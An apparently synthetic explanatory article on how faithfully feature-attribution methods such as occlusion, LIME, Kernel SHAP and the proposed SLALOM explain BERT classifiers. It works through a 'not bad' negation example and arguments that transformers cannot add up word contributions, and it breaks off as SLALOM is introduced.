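# How faithfully feature attributions explain BERT and other contextual language models

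## BERT, word scores and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google introduced in 2018. For each word of a text, it computes a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) that depends on the other words and their positions. Models with this property are called contextual language models. Adding a small output layer to BERT and training the whole model on labelled examples turns it into a classifier that can sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by topic. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each word of the input a score for its part in the result. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the text.

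Suppose a BERT classifier labels a review positive and the software highlights "moving", "superb" and "cast". Those words may not have driven the label, even though they look like sensible reasons for it. The classifier may instead have relied on the director's name, which happened to occur mostly in favourable reviews during training. Researchers disagree about whether any list of word scores can show which words drove the label in a model like BERT, and about whether a method has to examine the model's internals to do this well.

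BERT-type classifiers remain in use, although much larger language models now do some of this work. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found that the larger models often match or beat BERT-type models, but judged the BERT-type models more practical for labelling text on a large scale.

### How BERT gets from a sentence to a label

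BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), in front. In the design described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the model then adds together three learned vectors for each token: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. The sum has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. At this point, the vector for "bad" in fifth place doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

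That changes with self-attention, the operation at the centre of the Transformer, the type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed and that BERT uses. From each token's vector the model computes three more by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the comparisons into weights:

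$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad s_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparisons from growing so large that training stalls. The function that produces the weights is the softmax. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of matrices, the same formula reads

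$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The weights in each row are positive and sum to one, so the output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. If three tokens compare equally well with a query, each gets a weight of one third. Adding a fourth that compares just as well lowers their weights to one quarter each, even though nothing about the first three tokens has changed.

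The smaller BERT runs twelve such operations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. It joins their outputs and adds the result to the vector that the token brought into the layer. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. The smaller BERT has twelve of these layers and the larger version has 24. From the second layer on, the value vectors being averaged are already mixtures. By the last layer, the vector for "bad" can hold information from anywhere in the sentence. Information from other tokens can reach it only through attention, because no other step lets one token affect another. BERT's attention covers tokens on both sides, while a GPT-style model restricts each token to those on its left.

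Word order has to enter the model another way, because *attention* as written above uses only the tokens' vectors, not their positions. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states formally that if a Transformer receives no position signal, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the output vectors in the same way. This is because each comparison depends only on the two vectors involved, so it moves with them, and the weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. The next layer therefore receives the same vectors in shuffled order, and the same argument applies at every layer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls self-attention without positions "a set function rather than a sequence function". A BERT without position embeddings would have to give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same label with the same confidence.

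BERT can use word order because it adds position vectors at the input. Most newer encoders handle position differently. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists rotary position embeddings among the features that recent models have adopted from large language models. These rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a vector at the input. Both designs only make word order available, so we have to measure how much a trained classifier uses it.

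BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to guess hidden words in a few billion words of books and Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens for guessing, then replaces 80% of these with a special [MASK] token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers train all of the model's parameters on the labelled task, where [MASK] never appears. Devlin and colleagues noted this mismatch, which also matters for explanations because many attribution methods "remove" a word by replacing it with [MASK].

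For classification, BERT passes on only the final vector of the [CLS] token. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label, which yields one number per label, a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels the natural quantity to explain is the log odds. As Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, write it for an input $t$,

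$$F(t)=\log\frac{p(\text{positive}\mid t)}{p(\text{negative}\mid t)}=l_{\text{positive}}-l_{\text{negative}}$$

because both probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, +1 means a probability of about 73% for "positive", and −2 about 12%. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so that strong further evidence hardly moves them. Log odds have no such ceiling, which makes them easier to divide up among words.

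### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

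They therefore argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with the words that annotators marked as important has the same defect, because it rewards a method for showing what the model should have done. A method should also be able to explain the model's mistakes, and in those cases the words that seem sensible to people may be the wrong ones to highlight.

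An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at the task, because they could use the nicer-looking highlights to judge when to trust the label, but every highlight would still misrepresent how the classifier works. Real comparisons can have a milder form of this problem. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of TransSHAP, an attribution method for BERT, compared it with an older method by user preference. This is a fair way to choose a display, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

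Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be some input for which it misrepresents the model. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering.

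Fidelity is narrower and easier to compute. It is how well an explanation's scores predict the model's output when someone changes the input. Take an explanation that gives word $i$ the score $\phi_i$, and read it as a claim about every shortened version of the text. If $S$ is the set of words that remain, the claim is

$$F(S)\approx \phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the output with no words at all. Fidelity is high when the two sides stay close over many choices of $S$. Some methods fit this formula openly. Others never mention it, but Leemann and colleagues point out that people read their scores the same way: if a word contributes $\phi_i$, then taking it out should lower the output by $\phi_i$. Jacovi and Goldberg find the same idea behind highlighted text in general and call it the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other.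 They report it as something the field assumes and are careful not to endorse it.

High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Two classifiers can return identical log odds for every possible input but compute them differently. In one, an attention head in an early layer passes information from "not" to "bad" and reverses the effect of "bad". In the other, information from the two words reaches [CLS] separately, and a late layer detects the pair. Any explanation that predicts the outputs of one classifier predicts those of the other equally well. Much of the literature would treat such an explanation as faithful to both, because it assumes that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also state this assumption explicitly, but leave the debate over it to others. Much of the disagreement about looking inside the model depends on whether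 one accepts it. If the assumption holds, a method that explains the two classifiers differently has made an error, but if it doesn't, a method that cannot distinguish them has missed a real difference.

### What the methods use

Attribution methods differ in what information they use from the model. One family uses only inputs and outputs. These methods alter the text, often by masking words, and record how the prediction changes. They include LIME and methods that estimate Shapley values. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call such methods model-agnostic because they work on any classifier without access to its internals.

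Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They work backwards through the layers to compute how fast the output would change if the numbers in a word's input vector changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a well-known version, adds up these rates along a path from an empty input to the real one. Related methods pass shares of the output back from layer to layer using the activations, the numbers the network computed while making the prediction. Attention methods use the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, either as they are or combined across layers. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, use this three-way division into perturbation, gradient and attention methods when they compare explanations of BERT classifiers. Gradient and attention methods together make up white-box attribution, which uses the model's internals to score input words.

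Interventions on hidden representations go further, because the researcher changes something inside the model, such as replacing a token's vector in layer six with one from a different sentence, and observes the output. The 2024 paper *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* traces its use of the technique to Meng and colleagues, who located hidden states responsible for recalling particular facts and found that changing those states helped to edit the model's stored facts. The result of an intervention usually describes a layer and a position, and may not translate into a score for any word.

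Palikhe and colleagues also cover probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on BERT's hidden vectors to test whether they contain information such as a word's part of speech. Probing alone does not explain a prediction, because the vectors can contain information that the model does not use to make it.

### The phrase "not bad"

A very small example makes the disagreements easier to follow. Take a sentiment classifier and the two-word input "not bad", and suppose that masking words one at a time gives these log odds for "positive" (the numbers are invented):

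| Words left in the input | Log odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −1 | 27% |
| "bad" | −2 | 12% |
| "not", "bad" | +1 | 73% |

Each word alone makes the classifier lean towards "negative", but together they make it lean towards "positive". This is ordinary negation, which was already a test case before BERT. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) used the same phrase to look for units that handle negation in an older kind of sentiment network, and found some.

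If masking is a fair way to remove a word, the table contains everything we can learn about this classifier on these two words from its inputs and outputs alone. An attribution has to reduce these four numbers to one score for "not" and one for "bad".

### Access to the model and room in the explanation

Criticism of word scores for BERT often combines two complaints. Palikhe and colleagues, for instance, write that techniques built for older models often fail on language models because they cannot adequately capture attention flows and contextual embeddings. This could mean that a method such as LIME gets the scores wrong because it does not use the attention weights. It could also mean that even accurate scores for individual words cannot show how attention lets one word change the effect of another. Using the model's internals would address the first problem, but the second requires reporting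 more than a single score for each word, for example by adding a separate score for the pair "not" and "bad".

Existing methods show that access to a model's internals and the number of scores reported per word can vary independently. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimates scores for groups of words in a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, purely by removing tokens and recording the output. Without access to the model's internals, it still reports more than one score per word. Integrated gradients works through every layer of the network but returns a single number each for "not" and "bad", in the same format as LIME.

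## The case for explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone

A BERT classifier returns log odds for any text, including text with some words missing. Model-agnostic methods use only these inputs and outputs. They still take context into account, despite critics' objections, because every query runs the whole network. If "not" reverses the effect of "bad" somewhere in BERT's layers, the log odds for "not bad" already include the reversal. A method can therefore measure how attention affects the output without access to the attention weights.

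The scores also depend only on what the network outputs, not on how its developers built it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property implementation invariance, meaning that two models that return the same output for every input get the same scores. The two classifiers described earlier, which reach identical log odds for "not bad" by different routes, would therefore get identical explanations. Whether this is a strength depends on whether models with the same predictions reason alike, which is disputed.

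When they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued on practical grounds that a method that treats the model as a black box will work on classifiers not yet invented, and that developers can use it to compare very different models through the same kind of explanation. According to LIME's documentation, the user only has to supply a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for each label. A company can provide this even if it offers its classifier only over the internet and keeps the weights private. Mumuni and Mumuni add that some model-specific techniques interfere with the model and make its predictions worse, which querying cannot do.

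Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that querying a model can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, even when its accuracy is high. They used LIME to explain a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's highest-scored words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. However, the classifier used only which words were present, so the example does not show how well LIME works on a model that also uses their order.

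### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest model-agnostic method is occlusion, or leave-one-out. It removes one word, records the new output, and takes the difference as the word's score. If $N$ is the full set of words and $F$ the log odds,

$$\phi_i^{\text{occ}}=F(N)-F(N\setminus\{i\})$$

In the "not bad" example, the full text has log odds of +1. Removing "not" lowers them to −2, so "not" scores 3. Removing "bad" lowers them to −1, so "bad" scores 2. The scores sum to 5, but the log odds of the full text are only 1 higher than those of the empty text.

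Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that one word. Their sum exceeds the output because both include the joint effect of the two words. Separately, "not" contributes −1 and "bad" contributes −2, which would give −3. The actual output is +1, so the combination adds 4, and occlusion includes the full 4 in both scores.

Occlusion can also understate a word's importance. Suppose that either "superb" or "brilliant" alone raises the log odds to +3 and that having both raises them no further. Removing just one of the words then changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the label depends on them. For this reason, most model-agnostic methods remove words in many combinations.

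### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on many shortened versions of a text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) worked out mathematically what LIME's standard text version does.

For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME picks a number $s$ uniformly at random from 1 to $d$ and removes $s$ of those words at random. It sends the shortened text to the classifier and records the output $y$ and a list $z$, which has a one for each word kept and a zero for each word removed. By default it does this 5,000 times, removing about half the words on average.

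LIME then gives each shortened text a weight according to how close it is to the original. It measures closeness by the cosine distance between $z$ and the all-ones list $\mathbf 1$ that stands for the full text:

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(\frac{-d_{\cos}(\mathbf 1,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad d_{\cos}(\mathbf 1,z)=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s}{d}}$$

The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls as more words go. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, not on which. A text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The scores are the coefficients $\beta$ of a weighted ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large coefficients:

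$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,(y_i-\beta^{\top}z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ has an extra entry fixed at 1, so the fit includes a constant. The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 by default, which has little effect on the fit with 5,000 texts and a few dozen words. The outputs $y_i$ are normally probabilities rather than log odds.

Because LIME removes words at random, its scores vary from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output on a random shortened text $x$, the limit for word $j$ is

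$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{c_d}\Big\{\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_j f(x)]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[\pi z_k f(x)]\Big\}$$

The numbers $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on $d$ and $\nu$, so the model affects the result only through averages of its outputs. When the bandwidth is large, the formula reduces to something easier to read, up to a constant factor and terms that shrink as the text gets longer:

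$$\beta_j\approx \mathbb E[f(x)\mid w_j\in x]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[f(x)\mid w_k\in x]$$

LIME gives a word a high score if the model's average output is higher over texts that keep that word than over texts that keep some other word. It therefore measures a word's effect across many contexts, all of them fragments of the original text.

Mardaoui and Garreau then applied the formula to a model simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. It multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. TF-IDF is a standard measure that is high for a word that is frequent in the text but rare in other texts. If word $j$ has coefficient $\lambda_j$ and TF-IDF value $\phi(\xi)_j$ in the text $\xi$, the word's contribution to the output is plainly $\lambda_j\,\phi(\xi)_j$. LIME returns

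$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi(\xi)_j$$

which is that contribution up to a constant. The constant is not 1 because the model rescales the TF-IDF values of each text to a vector of length one, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but it closely matched 100 runs of LIME at the default setting.

A second test used a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". This test is slightly harder, since "about" matters only together with "everything". LIME gave high scores to those three words and scores near zero to the others. Both results are reassuring, because a method that failed on models like these would have little chance with BERT. But neither model uses word order, and the tree includes only one combination of words.

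The analysis also exposed a weakness. The bandwidth $\nu$ can change the sign of a word's score, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one text, with the same classifier throughout, "came" counted against the prediction when $\nu$ was near 0.1 and in favour of it when $\nu$ was above 0.2.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words and the payout is the change in output from the empty text to the full one. The calculation starts with no words, restores them one at a time in some order, and credits each word with the change that follows its return. Averaging over every possible order gives

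$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of words. "Order" here means only the order in which the calculation restores the words. Each word always returns to its own place in the sentence, so Shapley values do not measure the effect of rearranging it.

For "not bad" there are two such orders. Restoring "not" first changes the log odds by −1, and then restoring "bad" changes them by +2. In the other order, "bad" changes them by −2 and then "not" changes them by +3. The averages are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which sum to the output of 1. Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between the two words, whereas occlusion counted all of it in both scores.

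Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for dividing the output this way. They list three properties that an additive explanation should have. The scores and the base value should sum to the model's output. A feature absent from the input should score zero. And if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other words are, that word's score should not fall. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties, given an additive explanation and a fixed way of removing words. The theorem does not show that a sum suits BERT, and Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers cannot compute such sums.

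Sarpong and Commey write that the most consequential choice in a Shapley calculation is often what to replace a missing feature with. One option is a fixed replacement, such as [MASK]. Another is to average over replacements drawn from other data without considering the remaining words, and a third is to average only over replacements that are likely given those words. When words depend on each other, as they do in language, the second and third options give different Shapley values for the same model and text.

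Exact calculation requires the output for every subset of words, which means $2^n$ queries. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, avoids this by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but without the penalty and with a different weight for each subset $S$:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the fit to match both exactly. With these weights and every subset included, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's weights do not produce them. For a text of ten distinct words, the two methods distribute their weight over shortened texts as follows (each column has its own scale):

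| Words left out of ten | Combined weight in LIME | Combined weight in Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

LIME gives the most weight to texts close to the original, while Kernel SHAP weights texts with only one word left as heavily as texts with only one word missing, and this difference can change the explanation considerably. *An Unexpected Unity*, an earlier version of the same argument, found that the two weightings credit non-linear effects to different features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that a linear fit generally summarises each feature's average contribution, and the weights determine which average it is. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is one third, but a fit that weights all eight subsets equally gives each word one quarter.

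### What the scores for "not bad" include

With only two words, an equally weighted fit gives the same scores as Shapley values. For the four log odds in the table for "not bad", the fit has a constant of −1 and coefficients of 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Constant | Constant plus scores (output is +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
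| Equally weighted linear fit | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

LIME's default settings would give somewhat different numbers, because LIME weights the four texts unequally and works with probabilities. Even with equal weights, fitting the linear model to the four probabilities gives 0.19 for "not" and 0.04 for "bad", so "bad" now appears to help the positive label slightly.

The positive score for "not" depends on the presence of "bad". Given the single word "not" as input, every method here would score it −1. In "not bad", its Shapley value is the average of −1, its effect without "bad", and +3, its effect with "bad". A dictionary with a fixed sentiment for each word could not give "not" a negative score in one text and a positive score in another, so the complaint that these methods cannot register context is wrong.

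The zero for "bad" is harder to defend because it averages an effect of −2 without "not" and +2 with it. Someone who sees "bad" without a highlight will probably conclude that the classifier ignored the word, although no other word here has a larger effect on its own. The four outputs contain the information needed to correct that impression, but two scores cannot represent it.

LIME's users can at least check whether its word scores leave something out. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that when a model is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled texts and showing the result to the user. LIME's software returns this measure as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the fit accounts for. For "not bad" with equal weights, $R^2$ is 0.2, so the word scores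 miss four fifths of the variation, and a user who checked would have good reason not to rely on the highlights.

### How word order gets lost in practice

In every query, the remaining words keep their original order, so the output reflects BERT's response to that order. Explanation software can still lose this information afterwards. By default, LIME treats a text as a bag of words, so it removes all occurrences of a word together and gives them one score. In "The plot is not clever but the acting is not bad", the first "not" presumably makes the classifier more negative and the second more positive, and the two effects may cancel in that score.

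An option called `bow` controls this. When it is off, LIME scores word positions instead, so a word can matter the first time it appears but not the next. LIME's documentation tells users to switch `bow` off only if the classifier "uses word order in some way". BERT does, so running LIME on it with the default setting goes against these instructions.

Packages differ in whether they score a repeated word once or at each position. ELI5, which has its own version of LIME, also removes all copies of a word by default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* reverses the default, and ferret, a toolkit for transformers, always scores each position separately. Two studies that report using LIME on BERT may therefore have scored different things. Failure to separate two occurrences of "not" is a fault of the setting, so it is weak evidence about whether a faithful explanation needs BERT's internals.

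Deleting a word also moves the words after it. If LIME deletes "not" from "The film was not very bad", "very" and "bad" each move one place to the left. BERT then adds a different position vector to each word than it did before, so their input vectors change. The score for "not" therefore includes any effect of that shift as well as the effect of losing the word. A TF-IDF classifier does not use word positions, so deletion is much less of a problem there. In models with rotary embeddings, where attention depends on the distance between tokens, deletion changes the distance between words on opposite sides of the gap but not between words on the same side.

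Unlike deleting a word, replacing it with [MASK] keeps the other words in position. But [MASK] did not appear in BERT's fine-tuning data, so part of the change in output may come from the unfamiliar token rather than the loss of the word. Neither method isolates the word's effect.

Switching off LIME's `bow` option makes it treat repeated words separately, but it also makes LIME replace a word with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. That string isn't in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT splits it into several tokens. If the original word was a single token, this moves the later words to the right. The user can avoid the shift by choosing a different replacement, such as [MASK].

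Subword tokens raise a similar problem. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". Replacing the whole word with one [MASK] moves everything after it two places to the left, so keeping the positions takes three masks. The text masker in SHAP, the software package based on Lundberg and Lee's work, masks the model's own tokens instead. This can keep positions fixed, but some of its queries will hide only "un" and leave "watchable", which means the opposite. The package can also merge a run of masked tokens into one, which shortens the text again. A report of word scores for BERT should therefore state which unit the method removed and what replaced it.

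The display can lose word order too. LIME's software sorts its list of words by the size of their scores, not by their position in the sentence. TransSHAP, which Kokalj and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts SHAP to BERT-type classifiers and shows the scores in sentence order. Zia and Malik (2026) found in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* that the standard plots print Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian letters in the wrong order or disconnect them. Text-recognition software misread 82% to 98% of the characters in the labels, although the scores were unaffected.

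### Noise, cost and current use

Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs can take many queries. Occlusion needs only one per word plus one for the full text, but LIME defaults to 5,000 per explanation, and exact Shapley values for a 20-word sentence take more than a million. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but an image network took about ten minutes per prediction. If a hosted classifier charges for each request, explaining one label with LIME costs about 5,000 times as much as obtaining it. This expense weakens the practical case for model-agnostic methods on hosted models, where white-box attribution is impossible.

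Using fewer samples makes the scores noisier. The error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many queries. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee is little help in choosing a sample size, because the size it requires grows with $d^9e^{10/\nu^2}$, and at the default bandwidth the exponential alone is about $10^{69}$. Their experiments came close to the predicted values with 5,000 samples, so the guarantee is far too cautious, but they do not show how many samples BERT needs. Running LIME again with a different random seed is a simple check. If the top words change, the user should not rely much on their ranking.

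Researchers have found ways to use queries more efficiently. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of feature orders for a non-linear decision tree. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, draws subsets in proportion to their Kernel SHAP weights, always includes the empty and full sets, and corrects the weights for the probability that a subset is sampled at all. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) reduces the number of queries by using the structure of the data, and for text it concentrates on combinations of neighbouring words. This is reasonable when words mostly affect their neighbours, but BERT's attention can link words at opposite ends of a sentence.

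The basic approach has changed little, although the models have changed. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since updated to cover papers up to 2025, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) still describe model-agnostic explanation in the same terms. They also apply the idea to search systems, where the output to explain may be a document's score for a query. Zia and Malik call SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a trained model after the fact. Their experiments use logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which is close to the linear case in which LIME recovers the right answer up to a constant. The popularity of SHAP and LIME with such classifiers is weak evidence that their scores are faithful for BERT.

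## The case that one score per word is not enough

Access to BERT's weights would not produce better word scores for "not bad". The classifier in that example returns log odds of 0 for the empty text, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1 for both words. An additive explanation has only three numbers with which to reproduce these four outputs: a constant and one score per word. It can succeed only if "bad" has the same effect with and without "not", and here the two effects are +2 and −2. The gap between them, which is the joint effect that occlusion counted twice, is the interaction of the two words:

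$$F(\{\text{not},\text{bad}\})-F(\{\text{not}\})-F(\{\text{bad}\})+F(\varnothing)=1+1+2+0=4$$

The Shapley values, 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", therefore predict the classifier's outputs poorly. If someone reads them as parts of a sum, removing "not" should lower the log odds to 0, but the classifier returns −2. Removing "bad" should leave the log odds at +1, but they fall to −1. Even the equally weighted linear fit misses each of the four outputs by exactly 1, a quarter of the interaction. That fit has the smallest squared error of any additive explanation, so no method can do better with one score per word, even with access to every weight in the model.

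On this view, the remedy is to report more than one number per word. Leemann and colleagues argue more generally that a transformer cannot add up separate word contributions at all, so interactions are not limited to negation.

### Why attention averages words instead of adding them

Their proof starts from a property of the softmax: the attention weights of a token always sum to one. Take a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no position vectors, and give it texts that consist of a single token repeated $k$ times, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. Every copy has the same query, the same key and the same value vector $v$. All the comparisons come out equal, so each copy gets a weight of $1/k$, and the attention output is

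$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

whatever $k$ is. The rest of the network computes the log odds from this vector and from the input vector of the token that feeds the output layer. Neither depends on $k$, so the log odds are the same for one "perfect" as for thirty.

In an additive model, by contrast, if "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, each further copy must raise the log odds by 1.5. Even if the weight depends on position, the text with three copies must get a different output from the text with two, unless "perfect" has zero weight in third place. The only additive models this transformer can represent are those that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

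Adding attention heads or layers changes nothing. Each head returns the same vector for every $k$. After the first layer, all the copies still have identical vectors that don't depend on $k$, so the same argument applies to the next layer. In a GPT-style model, the second copy averages over two tokens and the third over three, but both averages are the same because the tokens' vectors are identical.

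### Where BERT departs from the proof

BERT differs from this transformer in two ways that matter for the proof. It adds position vectors, so the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical. It also puts [CLS] in front of every text, while the proof requires texts that contain only the repeated token. Leemann and colleagues treat [CLS] as an ordinary token in their analysis.

The presence of [CLS] is enough to break the argument. Suppose that [CLS] attends equally to itself and to all $n$ words. It then supplies a share $1/(n+1)$ of its own attention output, and this share shrinks as the text grows, so later parts of the network can recover the length. Let [CLS] have the value vector $(1,0)$ and word $i$ the value vector $(0,w_i)$. The attention output is

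$$s=\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\ \frac{\sum_i w_i}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the second entry by the first gives $\sum_i w_i$, which is an additive model. A feed-forward network can approximate this division over the limited range of text lengths that BERT accepts. A classifier with a [CLS] token can therefore be approximately additive, but it is still an open question whether training ever produces one.

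Leemann and colleagues offer a counting argument for the case of position vectors. To represent an additive model, the feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, while bounds on the number of input-output pairs that such a network can represent grow only slightly faster than its size. But these bounds concern arbitrary outputs, where the network has to memorise each pair. A regular function doesn't require this. For example, a linear model with ten weights gives the right sum for any number of texts. The claim that real BERT models cannot be additive therefore rests on experiments.

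### What transformers learn from additive data

Leemann and colleagues built an artificial language of ten words in which the correct way to score a text is to add up its words' weights. "Perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6. "Worst", "bad" and "ok" have the same weights with a minus sign, and "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" have a weight of zero. A text is a random string of these words, 15 words long on average and 30 at most. The sum of its weights gives the log odds, and a random draw with the matching probability decides its label.

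They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on such texts, keeping the position vectors, and then tested the models on the word "perfect" repeated more and more times. The correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each added copy. An ordinary two-layer network learned this with some error. The transformers returned nearly the same log odds at every length, however many layers they had.

But long strings of "perfect" are out-of-distribution inputs. The word makes up one in twenty of the training words, so a text of average length usually contains one copy or none. Fresh texts of the kind the models trained on are more informative. Leemann and colleagues fitted simple models to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 of these. The linear model had a mean squared error of 0.28 for a two-layer BERT and 0.45 for a BERT with the standard twelve layers, or typical errors of about 0.5 and 0.7 in the log odds. The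 true log odds in this language have a standard deviation of about 2.4. So BERT departed from addition even when addition was correct, but on ordinary texts the departure was moderate.

They also tried an additive model with a separate weight for every word at every position. It did worse than the linear model (0.48 for the two-layer BERT), although the linear model is a special case of it. The extra error must therefore come from how they fitted the additive model, so it isn't evidence against the format.

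Five outputs from a four-layer BERT show what the transformers do instead:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The top two rows imply that "perfect" contributes nothing in second place, so "worst perfect" should get −2.6, like "worst" alone. The actual output is 0.0, close to the average of 2.5 and −2.6. The paper adds the weights for the reverse order and gets +2.6, which is just as far off.

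### SLALOM: a value and an importance for each word

This averaging is the basis of the replacement that Leemann and colleagues propose, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value $v$, which is the log odds that the token would produce alone, and an importance $s$, which determines how much weight the token gets beside others:

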